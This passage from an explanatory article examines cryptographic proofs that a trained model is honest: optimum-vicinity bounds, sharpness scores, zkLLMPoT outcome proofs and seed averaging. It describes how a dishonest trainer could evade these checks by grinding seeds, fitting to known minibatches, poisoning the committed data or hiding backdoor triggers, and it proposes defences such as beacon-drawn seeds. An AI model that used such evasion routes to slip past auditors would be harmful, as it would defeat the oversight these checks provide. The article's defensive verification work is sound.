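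The verifier also has to fix the settings, because each λ has its own optimum. Tan and colleagues tried four values and kept the one with the best test accuracy. A trainer allowed to do the same can choose among four optima, and a trainer allowed to set λ freely can choose from a continuous range. Poisoned data also move the optimum, and the proof then shows that the model is close to the poisoned optimum.

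### The cost for simple models

The proof evaluates the gradient once over the dataset, however long training took. Proving took 13 minutes for Adult and 4.9 hours for Heart, compared with an estimated 145 hours for Garg and colleagues' method on a dataset of that size. The circuit had about 246 times fewer AND gates than one proving all 1,000 passes, but only about four times fewer multiplications, which matter more for some proof systems.

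The trainer and verifier also had to exchange up to 203 gigabytes. This kind of interactive proof convinces only the verifier who takes part, so each verifier would need a separate proof, though the model would not have to be trained again.

Tan and colleagues also tested support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. The proven distances ranged from 0.007 to 0.061 and were below 0.01 only for the two chess datasets. For these models, they show the required curvature only for the weights, not for the intercept, a constant added to every score. A verifier should apply the penalty to the intercept too, because otherwise the bound doesn't limit the intercept.

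### Why neural networks do not fit

Tan and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to some neural networks, because researchers have rewritten the training of certain networks as convex problems. They acknowledge that it doesn't apply to the networks Kaizen handles.

*Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) gives such a convex problem for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. On a given dataset, each unit is active for some examples and outputs zero for the others. If this pattern is known, the unit computes a weighted sum. The convex problem lists every possible pattern and gives each one its own weights, with a penalty that sets most of these weights to zero.

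The list is usually far too long. With n examples and r independent features, the number of patterns can reach

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 1,000 examples and 10 features, that is about 5 × 10^21. In practice, Pilanci and Ergen solve a smaller problem with a random sample of patterns. But the sample affects the optimum, so a trainer could try many samples and keep the one it prefers. The verifier would need a public seed again.

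The best network is also not unique. Reordering its hidden units doesn't change its outputs, but *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) shows that optimal networks can differ by more than the order of their units. Such networks make the same predictions on the training data but can make different predictions on new inputs, which are the ones a dishonest trainer cares about. *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (2024) shows that if the networks are wide enough, a continuous path of optimal networks connects any two optimal networks.

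Adding the squared penalty to the convex problem would give it a single optimum, but that optimum would no longer solve the ordinary training problem. The gradient check would also have to change, because the convex problem has constraints and its gradient need not be zero at the optimum. The trainer could instead prove that its loss is within G of a known lower bound, which would place the model within √(2G/λ) of the optimum.

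Deeper networks are even harder. For three layers, the computing time in *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) grows as the number of examples raised to the power 3(m₁ + 1)r, where m₁ is the width of the first layer. If m₁ and r are both 10, the exponent is 330. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) lists convex versions of other designs, including transformers, but their penalties differ from those in ordinary training. The suggested extension is therefore mathematically possible for small networks on simple data, but impractical as a check on the networks that companies train.

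### Scoring a network's stability

For deep networks, *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) proposes proving a score instead of a distance. The score builds on evidence that networks work better on new data if small changes to their weights barely increase the loss. A program draws a minibatch from the training data, measures how steeply the loss rises around the current weights, makes a small update and repeats this several times. The score is how much the steepness, relative to the loss, varies between steps, and a low score suggests a stable model.

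Across a grid of 1,152 image classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the gap between test loss and training loss. The researchers estimate that proving five training steps of the VGG-11 network would take 89 minutes, compared with 118,671 hours for a full 150-pass training run.

This proof again uses a public seed, which selects the minibatches. Five minibatches of eight examples contain only 40 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A trainer who knew which 40 could adjust the model until it scored well on them. The paper's definition makes the seed public but doesn't specify when to draw it. The trainer should commit to both the data and the finished model before a beacon supplies the seed.

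The score is also weak evidence about grinding. It detects faults that make the training examples pull the weights in conflicting directions, and a model trained from a lucky seed may have no such fault. In one test, a network with a backdoor scored about 16 times higher than a clean network with the same accuracy. But the researchers calculated both scores on clean data. A trainer who had poisoned the data could commit to the poisoned version, and the score would then be calculated on that. Tan and colleagues exclude forged datasets from their guarantee and note that it can be impossible to detect every manipulation from the model and its training data.

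### Proofs of measured outcomes

Another option is to prove how the model performs on a test. In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor first chooses what to measure, such as the loss, the difference in loss between two groups, or a refusal score. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the trainer has committed to the weights. The trainer then proves the result on those texts without revealing the weights.

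The time needed to prove something about the finished model doesn't depend on the length of training. For a 512-token text, benchmarks of the individual operations add up to 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. By comparison, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites 122 to 249 seconds for proving a single fine-tuning update of models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, even when the update changes only a small add-on to the model. At that rate, proving a thousand updates would take 34 to 69 hours.

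An outcome proof works well against a trainer who tries many seeds to get a high test score, because a lucky score hardly carries over to a test the trainer has not seen. If some seeds really produce better models, as with BERT-large, a verifier who cares only about performance has no reason to object to the trainer choosing them.

A proof about the finished model doesn't help with an individual borderline decision. The auditor can include a rejected loan applicant in the test, and the proof will confirm that the model rejects them. If 70% of seeds would have produced a model that accepts them, the proof won't show it. Optimum vicinity provides that kind of comparison because it ties the model to a reference the trainer did not choose.

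Rare behaviours are also easy to miss. If a model misbehaves on one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests have a 9.5% chance of including such an input, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 tests. At 131 seconds each, proving the results would take about 45 days on one graphics processor. The auditor would also have to know what to look for, such as poor results on unfamiliar inputs. Random tests would almost never contain the secret trigger of a backdoor.

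The proof uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so a borderline answer might differ from the deployed model's. *zkLLMPoT* warns against reading its certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

### Averaging over many seeds

A verifier could reduce the influence of any one seed by requiring the trainer to train k models and average their predictions. If a prediction varies between seeds with standard deviation σ, the average of k independent models has standard deviation σ/√k. Suppose an applicant's predicted probability of repaying a loan averages 0.53 over all seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the bank approves anyone above 0.5. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the applicant has a 27% chance of rejection with a single model and a 0.13% chance with the average of 25. With the same standard deviation, an applicant whose predictions average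 0.501 still faces a 46% chance of rejection when 25 models are averaged.

Averaging gives little protection if the trainer can choose which models to average. A trainer who trains 1,000 models and averages the 25 with the lowest predictions for one person lowers the result by 2.3σ, compared with 3.2σ for choosing the single lowest. The verifier should therefore require the trainer to derive all 25 seeds from one master seed. The trainer then gets only 40 complete sets from 1,000 runs, and choosing the set with the lowest average lowers the result by about 0.43σ. If a beacon supplies the master seed and the trainer can make only one commitment, the trainer can't lower the result this way at all.

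The average over seeds can differ from the optimum. In the parcel example with a starting weight of 0, the six possible divisions into minibatches give an average final weight of 3, while the best weight without a penalty is 4. Averaging removes the variation from minibatch sampling but not the effect of stopping after two updates, so the verifier still has to fix the length of training.

The main obstacle is that 25 models take 25 times as much compute to train, prove and run. Averaging the weights would leave only one model to run, but networks trained from different starting weights may have similar units in different places, and averaging them could ruin the model. Averaging predictions is therefore most realistic for small models or short fine-tuning runs, where a trainer could also grind most easily.
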